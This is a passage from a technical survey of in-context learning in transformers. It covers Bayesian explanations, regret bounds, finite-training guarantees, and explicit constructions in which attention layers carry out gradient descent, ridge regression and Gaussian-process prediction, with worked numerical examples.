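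$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)} .$$

If $r_n$ settles below zero, the odds shrink exponentially with the number of examples. Each example contributes evidence for $\theta^*$ through its own tokens, while the unnatural jump at its boundary can favour the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues bound the effect of the jumps and require, for every $\theta\neq\theta^*$,

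$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

The left side adds up how much worse $\theta$ forecasts each token of an example, on average. The right side is the largest misleading effect that the start of an example and the delimiter can have. Suppose the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. Each example then raises the natural log of the odds against the wrong concept by at least 1 on average. Over ten examples, the average increase is at least 10, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 22,000.

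Xie and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the model's most probable output becomes the best answer for the prompt's own distribution as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to satisfy because they add terms on the left and none on the right. If concepts vary continuously, some will always be too similar to separate. But those concepts also give similar predictions, and the bound on the excess error then shrinks roughly as $1/k$.

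The proof assumes that $\theta^*$ is one of the concepts behind the training text and that the jumps are improbable but not impossible under it. It also assumes that no concept makes the delimiter highly likely and that the model fits the training distribution perfectly. The proof extends the optimality theorem by showing that the Bayesian forecaster can succeed on prompts whose form almost never appears in training, provided the task itself is familiar.

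To test this, Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept and when it contained every possible transition at random, so varied text alone was not enough. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as the Bayesian account predicts for concepts with zero prior probability. Real text does not come from five hidden Markov models, so only tests on large language models can show whether the explanation extends to them.

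### The cost of not knowing the task

The theorem identifies the best forecaster but not how good it is. One way to measure this is to compare it with a forecaster that is given the true task from the start. The Bayesian forecaster's extra log loss is called its regret. Regret is central to universal prediction, the branch of information theory about forecasting when the source of the data is unknown.

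For a list of $m$ equally probable tasks, a short argument bounds the total regret. The Bayesian forecaster gives a whole sequence $s$ the average of the probabilities $P_i(s)$ under the tasks on the list. One of these is the probability $P_*(s)$ under the true task, so

$$Q(s)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^mP_i(s)\ge\frac1mP_*(s),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad -\log_2Q(s)\le-\log_2P_*(s)+\log_2 m .$$

The total regret is at most $\log_2 m$ bits for every sequence of any length. For unequal priors, Ortega and colleagues use the same bound with $\log_2(1/P(\theta^*))$ in place of $\log_2 m$, where $P(\theta^*)$ is the prior probability of the true task. Feder and Urbanke apply it to sequences in which each symbol stands for a pair of values according to a secret code. There are 259,459,200 distinguishable codes, so not knowing the right one adds at most 28 bits of loss over the entire sequence.

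Continuous parameters cost more, because the forecaster never finishes learning them. After $t$ observations, the data typically determine a parameter to within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. They can therefore distinguish about $\sqrt t$ values of each parameter, or $t^{k/2}$ combinations of $k$ parameters (here $k$ is no longer the length of an example). The logarithm of this number is

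$$\frac k2\log_2 t\ \text{ bits, up to a constant.}$$

This is only a heuristic, but *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) gives the same rate for smooth families, a regret of $k\log t/(2t)$ per observation.

At $t=1{,}024$, not knowing which of 16 hypotheses is true adds at most $\log_2 16=4$ bits to the total log loss, while not knowing the values of eight continuous parameters adds about $\tfrac82\times10=40$ bits, up to the constant. Each further doubling of the sequence adds about 4 bits for the parameters and leaves the limit for the hypotheses unchanged. In both cases, the extra loss per observation goes to zero as the sequence grows.

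The constant can matter at these lengths. Average regret equals the average divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the amount of information the data provide about the task. For linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior, this is $\tfrac12\mathbb E[\ln\det(I+X^\top X/\sigma^2)]$, which also governs how long a list of tasks must be to imitate the Gaussian. With eight dimensions, a noise variance of 0.25 and 1,024 examples, average regret is about 48 bits, 8 more than the rough formula gives.

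The same calculation explains the gain that Feder and Urbanke measured when they trained on two possible coin biases instead of all biases. Over 257 tosses of a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the two-value prior adds almost exactly 1 bit of loss and the uniform prior about 3.28 bits. The difference, 2.28 bits, agrees with the 2.29 bits they found, within measurement error.

Universal prediction also gives an argument for Bayesian forecasts that doesn't assume a known prior. Suppose a forecaster wants to minimize average regret on the task where it is largest. According to *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026), the best choice is again a Bayesian mixture, under the prior that makes the data most informative about the task, if such a prior exists. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, show that mixtures using variants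 of the Jeffreys prior achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret for many smooth families as sequences grow long. A trained network has a different prior because its expected loss weights tasks by how often they occur in training, so the network that minimizes this loss can do badly on rare tasks.

### A bound for finite training

Wakayama and Suzuki extend the theory to a limited amount of training data. Their prompts come from a mixture of $T$ families of tasks, such as linear functions and more flexible curves. For each prompt, a program picks a family, then a function from it, then $n$ noisy examples of that function. The training set contains $N$ such prompts.

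They analyse a simplified transformer with uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight:

$$M(\text{prompt})=\rho\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\phi(x_i,y_i),\;x_{k+1}\Big).$$

Here $k\le n$ is the number of examples seen so far. The network $\phi$ converts each example into $m$ nonnegative features that sum to one, and $\rho$ converts the new input and the average of these features into a forecast. The averaged features work like a histogram of the examples. Averaging discards the order of the examples, but this loses nothing essential because the Bayesian forecast does not depend on that order.

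For the network with the lowest average error on the training set, the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

$$m^{-2\alpha/(d+1)}+\frac{m}{nN}+\frac1N,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the dimension of the inputs and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast responds to small changes in the prompt. The first term is the error of approximating that forecast with $m$ features. More features reduce it but require more data, which the second term reflects. The third term depends only on the number of prompts, so longer prompts cannot make up for too few tasks.

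With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms together become $(nN)^{-2\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)}$. In eight dimensions with $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-2/11$, so halving this part of the bound requires about 45 times as much data. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that large language models have so much training data that essentially only the posterior variance remains, but their bound gives little support for this when inputs have many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and $\alpha=1$, ten trillion examples reduce the same factor by only 6% compared with a single example. Real models may do much better than this upper bound, but if so, the reason must be structure that the theorem does not use.

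A second theorem concerns uncertainty about the family. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of the true family and $B_f$ a bound on the size of the functions. After $k$ examples, the posterior variance is at most

$$\text{minimax risk of the true family}+5B_f^2\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}e^{-Dk/2}+(T-1)e^{-Ck}\Big).$$

The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error a predictor can achieve when given the true family from the start. The constants $D$ and $C$ are larger when each example gives clearer evidence against the wrong families. The extra error from having to consider the other families therefore shrinks exponentially, and if $D$ and $C$ stay fixed, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $T$. As with regret, choosing from a finite list adds little error, while learning the function within the family takes longer. In experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer, about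 three examples were often enough to identify the family.

A third theorem covers the case where the input distribution changes at test time but the tasks and noise stay the same. The Bayes gap can then change by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The constant depends on how sharply the Bayesian forecast and the network respond to changes in the prompt. The posterior variance has no such added term, because it depends only on the new prompts and not on the network. The theorem limits how much a small shift can increase the Bayes gap, but it does not show that a trained model will handle a large shift well.

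These theorems also assume that the inputs and functions are bounded, that the number of families is finite, and that each example on average provides evidence against every wrong family. The bound on the Bayes gap holds only for uniform attention. Wakayama and Suzuki leave open the case of softmax attention, where the attention weights depend on the whole prompt. They also assume that training finds the parameters with the lowest error on the training set. The phrase "provably Bayesian" in their title therefore applies to those parameters, and the theorems don't show that gradient descent finds them.

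### What optimality leaves open

Training is sure to reach the optimum only with a large enough network, unlimited data and perfect optimization. If the network cannot represent the posterior predictive, even perfect training leads only to the closest function it can represent, which need not be the posterior predictive for any prior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats the posterior predictive as the ideal and a model's sensitivity to the order of examples as a deviation from it. This is consistent with the theorem, but it uses the posterior predictive to judge models rather than to describe what they do.

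Even for an imperfect model, the identity behind the theorem holds, and the model's excess log loss equals its average divergence from the posterior predictive. A model with a small excess therefore makes forecasts close to the posterior predictive on typical prompts. If the excess is 0.01 bits per token, a standard inequality implies that the probabilities the two assign to any event differ by less than 0.06 on average.

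This guarantee does not extend to rare prompts. If a kind of prompt makes up one millionth of the training data, an error of 5 bits on it adds only 0.000005 bits to the expected loss. If a prompt never appears in training, the model's predictions on it do not affect the loss at all. Ortega and colleagues raise this problem for sequences longer than those in training, where the forecast depends on how the network generalizes.

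Experiments by Xie and colleagues show that a model's average loss can be a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, their 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out documents and answered 85% of the in-context prompts correctly. An LSTM with a quarter as many weights had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 96% correctly. They suggest that the LSTM may have benefited from its similarity to a hidden Markov model.

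The proof also uses no property of transformers. It applies to an LSTM, or to a table with one stored forecast for every possible prompt, so it does not show how a transformer computes its answer. A network could compute the ridge regression forecast by averaging over a posterior, solving a system of linear equations, or taking gradient descent steps on the examples in the prompt, and the loss would be the same in each case.

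## The view that the model runs a learning algorithm on the prompt

In 2022, two groups independently proposed that a transformer learns from its prompt much as an ordinary statistical program learns from a data set. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the network's intermediate vectors encode a small model, such as a regression vector $w$, which the network updates as examples arrive. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the forward pass builds a loss function from the examples and reduces it by gradient descent.

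This view describes how the model computes its forecast, so it can be true together with the Bayesian view, which describes only the forecast itself. For example, gradient descent on the ridge regression objective converges to the ridge estimate, which is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior. We still have to work out how much depth and width a transformer needs to run such a procedure, and whether similar procedures work for other priors.

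### One attention layer as one gradient step

Take the average squared error on the prompt, $\frac1{2n}\sum_j(w\cdot x_j-y_j)^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ from $w=0$ gives

$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,x_j,\qquad w_1\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,(x_j\cdot x).$$

The forecast multiplies each output $y_j$ by a dot product between two inputs and adds up the results, which is also what linear attention does. To make the match exact, von Oswald and colleagues put each example into a single token $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$ and the new input into the token $(x,0)$. They then choose the query, key and value matrices

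$$W_Q=W_K=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{n}I,$$

where $P$ multiplies the output of attention before the layer adds it to the token. Linear attention here adds up the examples without dividing by $n$, so $P$ supplies that factor. The query and key of a token are now its input followed by a zero, and its value is $(0,-y_j)$. Token $i$ becomes

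$$\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\y_i\end{pmatrix}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j}(x_j\cdot x_i)\begin{pmatrix}0\\-y_j\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\y_i-w_1\cdot x_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new input's token becomes $(x,-w_1\cdot x)$, and flipping the sign of its last entry gives the prediction. Starting from a different vector $w_0$ requires replacing the bottom row of $W_V$ with $(w_0^\top,-1)$ and the zero in the new input's token with $-w_0\cdot x$.

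The vector $w_1$ doesn't appear in any token. The layer instead replaces each output with its residual, the part that $w_1$ fails to explain. This is enough to continue, because

$$(w_1+\Delta)\cdot x_j-y_j=\Delta\cdot x_j-(y_j-w_1\cdot x_j).$$

The second step, from $w_1$ on the original outputs, is therefore the same as a first step from zero on the residuals. A second layer with the same matrices takes this step, and each layer in a deeper stack takes one more. From the second layer on, the new input's token no longer holds a zero, so a mask has to keep that token out of the sum.

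### More layers for a more accurate answer

With enough steps this procedure reaches least squares. Ridge regression needs an extra term that pulls the estimate towards zero. Half the ridge objective has the gradient $(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)w-X^\top y$, so a step of size $\eta$ is

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\sigma^2)\,w+\eta\sum_j(y_j-w\cdot x_j)\,x_j .$$

Kang and colleagues implement this kind of update by giving each token a slot $u_i$ for its current fitted value $w\cdot x_i$, which starts at zero. Taking the dot product of the formula above with $x_i$ gives

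$$u_i\leftarrow(1-\eta\sigma^2)\,u_i+\eta\sum_j(x_j\cdot x_i)(y_j-u_j).$$

Attention computes the sum, using the inputs to form the queries and keys and $y_j-u_j$ to form the values. A linear map at each position computes the shrinkage term $-\eta\sigma^2u_i$.

Suppose the prompt contains the example $x=1$, $y=1$ twice, with $\sigma^2=0.25$ as before. Then $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ are both 2, and the exact estimate is $2/2.25\approx0.889$. Steps of size 0.4 follow the rule $w\leftarrow0.1\,w+0.8$, so three layers give 0.8, 0.88 and 0.888. Each layer removes nine tenths of the remaining error, adding about one correct decimal place.

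A single step of size $1/2.25$ would have given the exact answer for this prompt. But the step size is fixed in the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, while $X^\top X$ varies. The table shows the effect of a step size of 0.4 when the same example appears different numbers of times.

| Times seen | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Exact ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
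| 2 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 1.200 | 0.840 | 0.948 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 2.000 | −0.200 | 2.220 | 0.952 |

The steps are too short with one copy, and with five they overshoot by more each time. In general, if $X^\top X$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$ in some direction, each step multiplies the error in that direction by $1-\eta(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. The process converges only if $\eta<2/(\lambda_{\max}+\sigma^2)$, and it converges slowly in directions where $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$.

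Dividing the step by the number of examples solves much of the problem with prompt length. With steps of $0.8/n$, five copies give 0.800, 0.928 and 0.948. This scaling doesn't help when the eigenvalues within one prompt differ widely, and adding layers is then the simplest remedy.

### What small trained models do

To see whether training produces these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression with ten examples in ten dimensions. They compared it with one gradient step, with a step size tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss and made almost the same predictions, and they got worse together when the scale of the inputs changed.

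The trained layer could make the same predictions as the constructed one through a different computation, so the researchers also compared the weights. A layer gives the same output if one matrix product is doubled and another is halved. After correcting for this, they found that the trained matrices closely matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights also produced a layer with the same loss, which would be surprising if the two solutions worked differently.

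Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent, GD++, matched them closely. It also changes the inputs at every layer, by

$$x_i\leftarrow\Big(I-\gamma\sum_jx_jx_j^\top\Big)x_i .$$

This turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $X^\top X$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma=0.5$, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2 become 0.25 and 0.162, so their ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5 and gradient descent converges faster. For a model with five different layers, the researchers had to tune ten parameters to get this match, and averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the loss. The evidence for that model therefore comes mostly from its predictions.

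The constructions also assume that each input shares a token with its output, but in the standard experiment the two occupy separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step instead of two. The first layer's output at each input became sensitive to the token that followed, which is consistent with that layer copying each output next to its input. This worked only with softmax attention in the first layer.

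Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, study how softmax also changes the gradient step, using classification with input vectors of length one. For such inputs, $\exp(x_j\cdot x/s^2)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_j-x\rVert^2/2s^2)$, so softmax attention gives more weight to examples close to the new input. They show that one softmax layer can carry out one step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a nonlinear function by comparing inputs through this measure of closeness. The softmax denominator acts as a variable step size, making the step smaller when many examples lie near the new input. Their trained one-layer models behaved much like this construction.

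### Ridge regression one example at a time

Gradient descent improves the whole estimate a little at each layer. Akyürek and colleagues also give a construction whose estimate is exact after each example. It uses four operations that a single transformer layer can carry out: moving numbers between positions, multiplying small matrices, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant.

The difficulty in ridge regression is the inverse of $A=X^\top X+\sigma^2I$. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse when a new example adds $xx^\top$ to $A$:

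$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

In the one-dimensional case, $A^{-1}$ is $1/0.25=4$ before any examples. The first example, $x=1$, changes it to $4-16/5=0.8$, and the second changes it to $0.8-0.64/1.8\approx0.444$. Multiplying each new value by $X^\top y$, which is 1 after the first example and 2 after the second, gives the exact estimates 0.8 and 0.889.

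Each update takes a fixed number of layers, so the depth grows with the number of examples instead of the desired accuracy. The intermediate vectors need on the order of $d^2$ entries to store the inverse, whereas a gradient step needs only on the order of $d$. The construction gives the whole posterior, including the covariance of $w$, $\sigma^2A^{-1}$, which here falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.111. Gradient descent computes only an approximate posterior mean.

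Akyürek and colleagues then compared trained transformers with textbook algorithms. Their best model had 16 layers and vectors of length 512. They tested noisy data in eight dimensions, using five ratios of noise variance to prior variance. For each ratio, they compared the transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression under five candidate penalties, and the closest match used the penalty that gives the Bayesian answer.

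On noiseless data, the algorithm that best matched the model changed with the model's depth. One gradient step matched a one-layer model best, though still poorly. Ridge regression with a positive penalty best matched models with two to four layers, and least squares, which is the Bayesian answer here, best matched those with eight or more. The researchers call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions".

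A network that ran more and more steps of a single iterative method would produce this sequence without switching algorithms. It would look first like one gradient step, then like ridge regression and finally like least squares. On noiseless data, $t$ gradient steps from zero recover the share $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of the true vector's component in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Ridge regression with penalty $c$ recovers the share $\lambda/(\lambda+c)$. Both methods shrink the components in poorly measured directions most, and both approach least squares, gradient descent as $t$ grows and ridge regression as $c$ falls.

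The trained models were also narrower than the Sherman–Morrison construction allows. Vectors of length 16 were enough for ridge-like predictions in eight dimensions, where $d^2$ is 64, and vectors of length 32 were enough in sixteen dimensions, where $d^2$ is 256. These narrow models therefore probably do not store the full inverse in each vector.

### Lasso and the choice between algorithms

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of layers needed for a given accuracy, which neither of these earlier results does. The bounds apply to a transformer that replaces the softmax with a simpler function, which sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of tokens.

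For ridge regression, at most three heads per layer and about

$$2\kappa\,\ln\frac{B}{2\varepsilon}$$

layers are enough to bring the forecast within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one. Here $B$ bounds the size of the forecasts, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X+\sigma^2I$. The errors of the individual layers add up without compounding, because gradient descent on a convex loss doesn't amplify small mistakes. Under a Gaussian prior, the number of layers needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible expected loss also grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

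This can still take many layers when $\kappa$ is large. With 40 Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, as in the experiment of Garg and colleagues, $\kappa$ is roughly 30, so the bound requires about 140 layers for each further decimal place of accuracy. Plain gradient descent with the best fixed step would still leave almost half the error in the slowest direction after 12 steps. The 12-layer transformer in that experiment reached an average squared error of 0.0006, so it probably used a faster method, such as GD++ or steps of different sizes.

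Bai and colleagues also cover Lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients exactly to zero, which is useful when only a few inputs matter. In their construction, attention takes the gradient step, and a feed-forward network with at most $2d$ hidden units moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The general bound on the number of layers grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ in the objective doubles the bound. Lasso finds the peak of the posterior under a prior that favours small coefficients, so it differs from the Bayesian forecast under squared error, which uses the posterior mean.

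A single transformer can also choose between algorithms. Suppose the noise has one of $K$ possible levels and the prompt doesn't specify which. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that splits the examples into two groups, runs ridge regression with $K$ penalties on the first group and measures the errors on the second. Three further layers then select the penalties with the lowest error. When $n$ and $d$ are large, the expected loss exceeds the Bayesian optimum by at most an amount of order $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$, so halving this bound takes eight times as many examples.

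Another of their constructions uses one attention layer with six heads to check whether all outputs are 0 or 1. If they are, it applies logistic regression, a standard classification method, and if they clearly aren't, it applies linear regression. In experiments, a 12-layer transformer trained on four noise levels came close to the Bayesian error at both levels the researchers tested. Models trained on only one of these two levels did well at that level and worse at the other.

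Panwar and colleagues object that none of this requires a separate step of selection. When tasks come from several families, the exact Bayesian forecast is

$$\beta_1(\text{prompt})\,m_1+\dots+\beta_K(\text{prompt})\,m_K,$$

where $m_k$ is the Bayesian forecast for family $k$ and $\beta_k$ is that family's posterior probability. As examples accumulate, one $\beta_k$ approaches 1 and the average looks like a choice. To test this, they trained a transformer on ten-dimensional regression in which the first component of $w$ was either 3 or −3 and the other components were Gaussian. Its error agreed with that of the exact average at all prompt lengths.

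Selection and averaging give nearly the same forecast once the family is clear, so the short prompts in this experiment are the most useful for telling them apart. The results on those prompts favour averaging as a description of the model's predictions. A network could still approximate the average by comparing the errors of several fits, since Bai and colleagues' construction also outputs a weighted combination when several candidates have similar errors.

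### A design for a finite list of tasks

Gradient descent on the prompt cannot produce the memorizing predictor, which requires the network to store the list of slopes. In the earlier example with listed slopes −1, 0.5 and 2, two copies of $x=1$, $y=1$ give a Bayesian estimate of 0.571. Gradient descent on the ridge objective converges to 0.889 whatever slopes are on the list.

The formula for the posterior weights suggests how. What follows is a derivation from that formula and does not describe any particular trained network. Let

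$$b=\frac1n\sum_jy_jx_j,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_jx_jx_j^\top .$$

A feed-forward network first computes the products $y_jx_j$ and $x_jx_j^\top$ at each example. An attention head that gives every example the same weight then averages them and delivers $b$ and $C$ to the position of the new input. A second feed-forward network gives each stored vector $w_i$ the score

$$s_i=\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\Big(w_i\cdot b-\tfrac12\,w_i^\top C\,w_i\Big).$$

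For a fixed prompt length, this score is linear in the entries of $b$ and $C$, so computing it takes one row of weights per task. A softmax over the $M$ scores gives exactly the posterior probabilities $p_i$, and the forecast is $\sum_ip_i\,(w_i\cdot x)$.

In the example, $b$ and $C$ are both 1 and $n/\sigma^2=8$, so the hypotheses −1, 0.5 and 2 have scores of −12, 3 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.000, 0.953 and 0.047, which give an estimate of 0.571.

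The products and the softmax need more than a textbook layer. Ordinary feed-forward networks can only approximate products, though to any accuracy on bounded inputs. They also contain no softmax, but they can approximate its exponentials and division in the same way. Alternatively, the model can store the tasks as $M$ extra tokens and use softmax attention to compare $b$ and $C$ with them.

The width of this design grows with $M$, but its depth doesn't. In $d$ dimensions, each task takes $d(d+3)/2$ weights for its score and $d$ for the stored vector, a total of 52 when $d=8$. A list of 32,768 tasks therefore takes about 1.7 million weights. The $d$ numbers in $w_i$ determine the weights for its score, so a design could use fewer weights per task, but for a random list the total must still grow in proportion to $M$. An observer could recover every listed vector from the network's forecasts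 on long, nearly noiseless prompts, so the weights must contain at least as much information as the list.

A circuit of the same general kind appears in trained transformers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences from a finite list of ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. They removed connections one at a time and measured the effect on the output. In models that had memorized the list, the first attention layer attended mainly to the previous state, and the second pooled information across the whole sequence. A final feed-forward network combined this pooled information with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities.

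Gibson and colleagues use models whose vectors have only 64 numbers. They find evidence of a maximum list length beyond which such a network can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. This is consistent with the idea that a longer list requires more memory.

### Constructing the whole predictive distribution

The regression constructions described so far give only the mean of the forecast. Kang and colleagues extend them to the full posterior predictive distribution for Gaussian process regression. In this kind of regression, the kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values of a random curve at two inputs vary together. When $k(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, Gaussian process regression becomes linear regression with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights.

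Let $G$ be the matrix of kernel values between the examples and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between the examples and the new input. The forecast for the output is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean}=k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad\text{variance}=k(x,x)+\sigma^2-k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x .$$

Both expressions apply the same inverse, one to $y$ and the other to $k_x$. In the construction, the first attention layer computes $k_x$. Each later layer takes one step of the same iterative method for both products, in parallel slots of the tokens.

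In the one-dimensional example with a new input $x=1$, the vectors $y$ and $k_x$ are both $(1,1)$, so both give the same sequence, 0.8, 0.88, 0.888. After three steps, the mean is 0.888 and the variance is $1.25-0.888=0.362$. The exact variance is 0.361, of which 0.25 is noise and 0.111 is uncertainty about the slope.

A small feed-forward network turns the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\tau$ into the two coefficients $\mu/\tau$ and $-1/(2\tau)$. The logarithm of a Gaussian density at $t$ is, up to a constant, the first coefficient times $t$ plus the second times $t^2$. The network therefore computes this expression at the midpoint of each of a row of $C$ bins (here $C$ is a number, not the matrix above), and a softmax converts the results into probabilities. The total error is at most of the order of

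$$e^{-aL}+\delta+\frac1C+\text{the probability outside the bins},$$

where $L$ is the number of attention layers, $\delta$ is the error of the small network and $a$ depends on the eigenvalues of $G$. The last three terms are cheap to reduce, so depth is usually the bottleneck. Kang and colleagues note that recent versions of TabPFN, the network for small tables of data, have 18 or 24 layers instead of 12 and are markedly more accurate.

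The construction also predicts the failure in the step-size table above. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ grows with the number of examples, so gradient descent with a step size tuned to one range of lengths can diverge on longer prompts. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer models with 64 to 128 examples per prompt and tested them with 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply when attention summed over the examples but stayed stable when attention divided by the sum of its weights, as softmax does.

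Depth is still needed with normalization. For the smooth Gaussian-shaped kernel used in that test, the eigenvalues of the system spread further apart as examples accumulate, and the depth that the theory shows is sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. This result holds for a design with a single fixed step size. The trained models were less constrained, and they also improved when training covered a wider range of prompt lengths.

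### When depth helps

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask what extra layers add when the total amount of communication is fixed. In their model, each layer pools a few numbers from the examples and passes them on. They compare, for example, one layer that passes eight numbers with eight layers that pass one number each. In the deep network, the second measurement can depend on the result of the first, while the shallow network's measurements are all fixed in advance.

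For a Gaussian prior, the network gains nothing by using earlier results to choose its next measurement. The posterior covariance depends on which directions the network measures but not on the results, so no result can change which measurement is best. Raj and Reddy prove that one layer can do as well as many, and their trained models all reached about the same loss.

They then construct a prior in which results do matter. Each of 256 possible vectors corresponds to a path through a binary tree with eight levels of branching, and each of the 255 branching points has its own coordinate. A vector is nonzero only at the points along its path, and the sign of each entry gives the direction the path takes there. A deep network can measure the first coordinate, follow its sign to the next branching point and measure there. A shallow network can measure the sum of the coordinates at each level,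 but scaling that sum to the same noise level weakens the signal by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every further level.

This prior is a uniform distribution over a finite list, so the exact answer is a memorizing predictor. The eight-layer model had a lower error than a one-layer model with the same budget, though it did not match the best adaptive strategy the researchers calculated. On one prompt, the researchers also recorded the settings that determine what each layer measures, then inserted them while the model processed another prompt. The error rose most when the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. This is direct evidence that later measurements depended on earlier results.

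The result for Gaussian priors is compatible with the finding that depth improves ridge regression, because the two concern prompts of different lengths. Raj and Reddy let the number of examples go to infinity while keeping some noise in the average. With independent inputs of equal variance, $X^\top X/n$ then becomes the identity matrix, so the model doesn't need to invert it. In a short prompt, $X^\top X$ differs from one prompt to the next, and the extra layers invert it.

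### Gradient descent as an affordable approximation to Bayes

Small models resemble gradient descent even though the Bayesian forecast is optimal. Panwar and colleagues propose that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a model of limited capacity can compute. They point out that gradient descent on a convex problem approaches the optimum with more steps, and that larger transformers come closer to the Bayesian predictor. They also cite evidence that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent make predictions similar to Bayesian ones.

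Part of this proposal follows from the loss. The expected squared error is the Bayes gap (the mean squared difference between the model's forecast and the Bayesian one) plus a term that no model can change, so the best model of any given size is the one with the smallest gap. The proposal also claims that, for small models, the function closest to the Bayesian forecast is a gradient step, which does not follow from the loss alone.

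For regression with standard Gaussian inputs and weights, we can calculate how good one step can be. The estimate $\eta X^\top y$ has an expected squared error, per dimension, of

$$1-2\eta n+\eta^2n\,(n+d+1+\sigma^2),$$

which is smallest at $\eta=1/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$. With 16 examples, eight dimensions and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the best step has an error of about 0.37, where predicting zero has an error of 1 and exact ridge regression about 0.03. One step is therefore a crude substitute for the Bayesian answer, but its optimal size already depends on the noise and the prior. Theorems on training show that a single linear attention layer can indeed converge to a step of this kind, with a matrix in place of the number $\eta$.

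The proposal makes the two views compatible but limits when the gradient view applies. Gradient descent approximates Bayes well only if the prior makes ridge regression, or something close to it, the right answer. For a short list of tasks, a model of the same size could do better by storing the list, as the example with three slopes shows. If limited capacity is the explanation, the procedure should change with the prior. Raj and Reddy's results fit this prediction, since depth made no difference with their Gaussian prior but produced an adaptive search with the tree. They present that search as a step towards connecting the two views.

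The hypothesis is harder to test where it would be most useful. Panwar and colleagues introduce it partly to explain why transformers trained on small neural networks perform much like gradient descent. The exact Bayesian forecast for those tasks takes too much computation to be practical, so it is hard to tell whether gradient descent is the best approximation possible with limited computation or just a reasonably good one. The one-layer models of Akyürek and colleagues are a further difficulty, because even the closest gradient step did not describe them well.

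### Existence and training

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training reaches them, and many other weights usually give the same forecast. Gradient steps and Sherman–Morrison updates can both produce the ridge estimate, though they use different widths and intermediate quantities, so we can't tell from either construction which method a given network uses.

Bai and colleagues bound how many training sequences a transformer needs for in-context linear regression. Their theorem applies to the weights with the lowest average error on those sequences. Gradient-based training can stop at other weights, even when a perfect solution exists, because a transformer's error is not a convex function of its weights.

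## The claim that many training tasks make the model depart from Bayes

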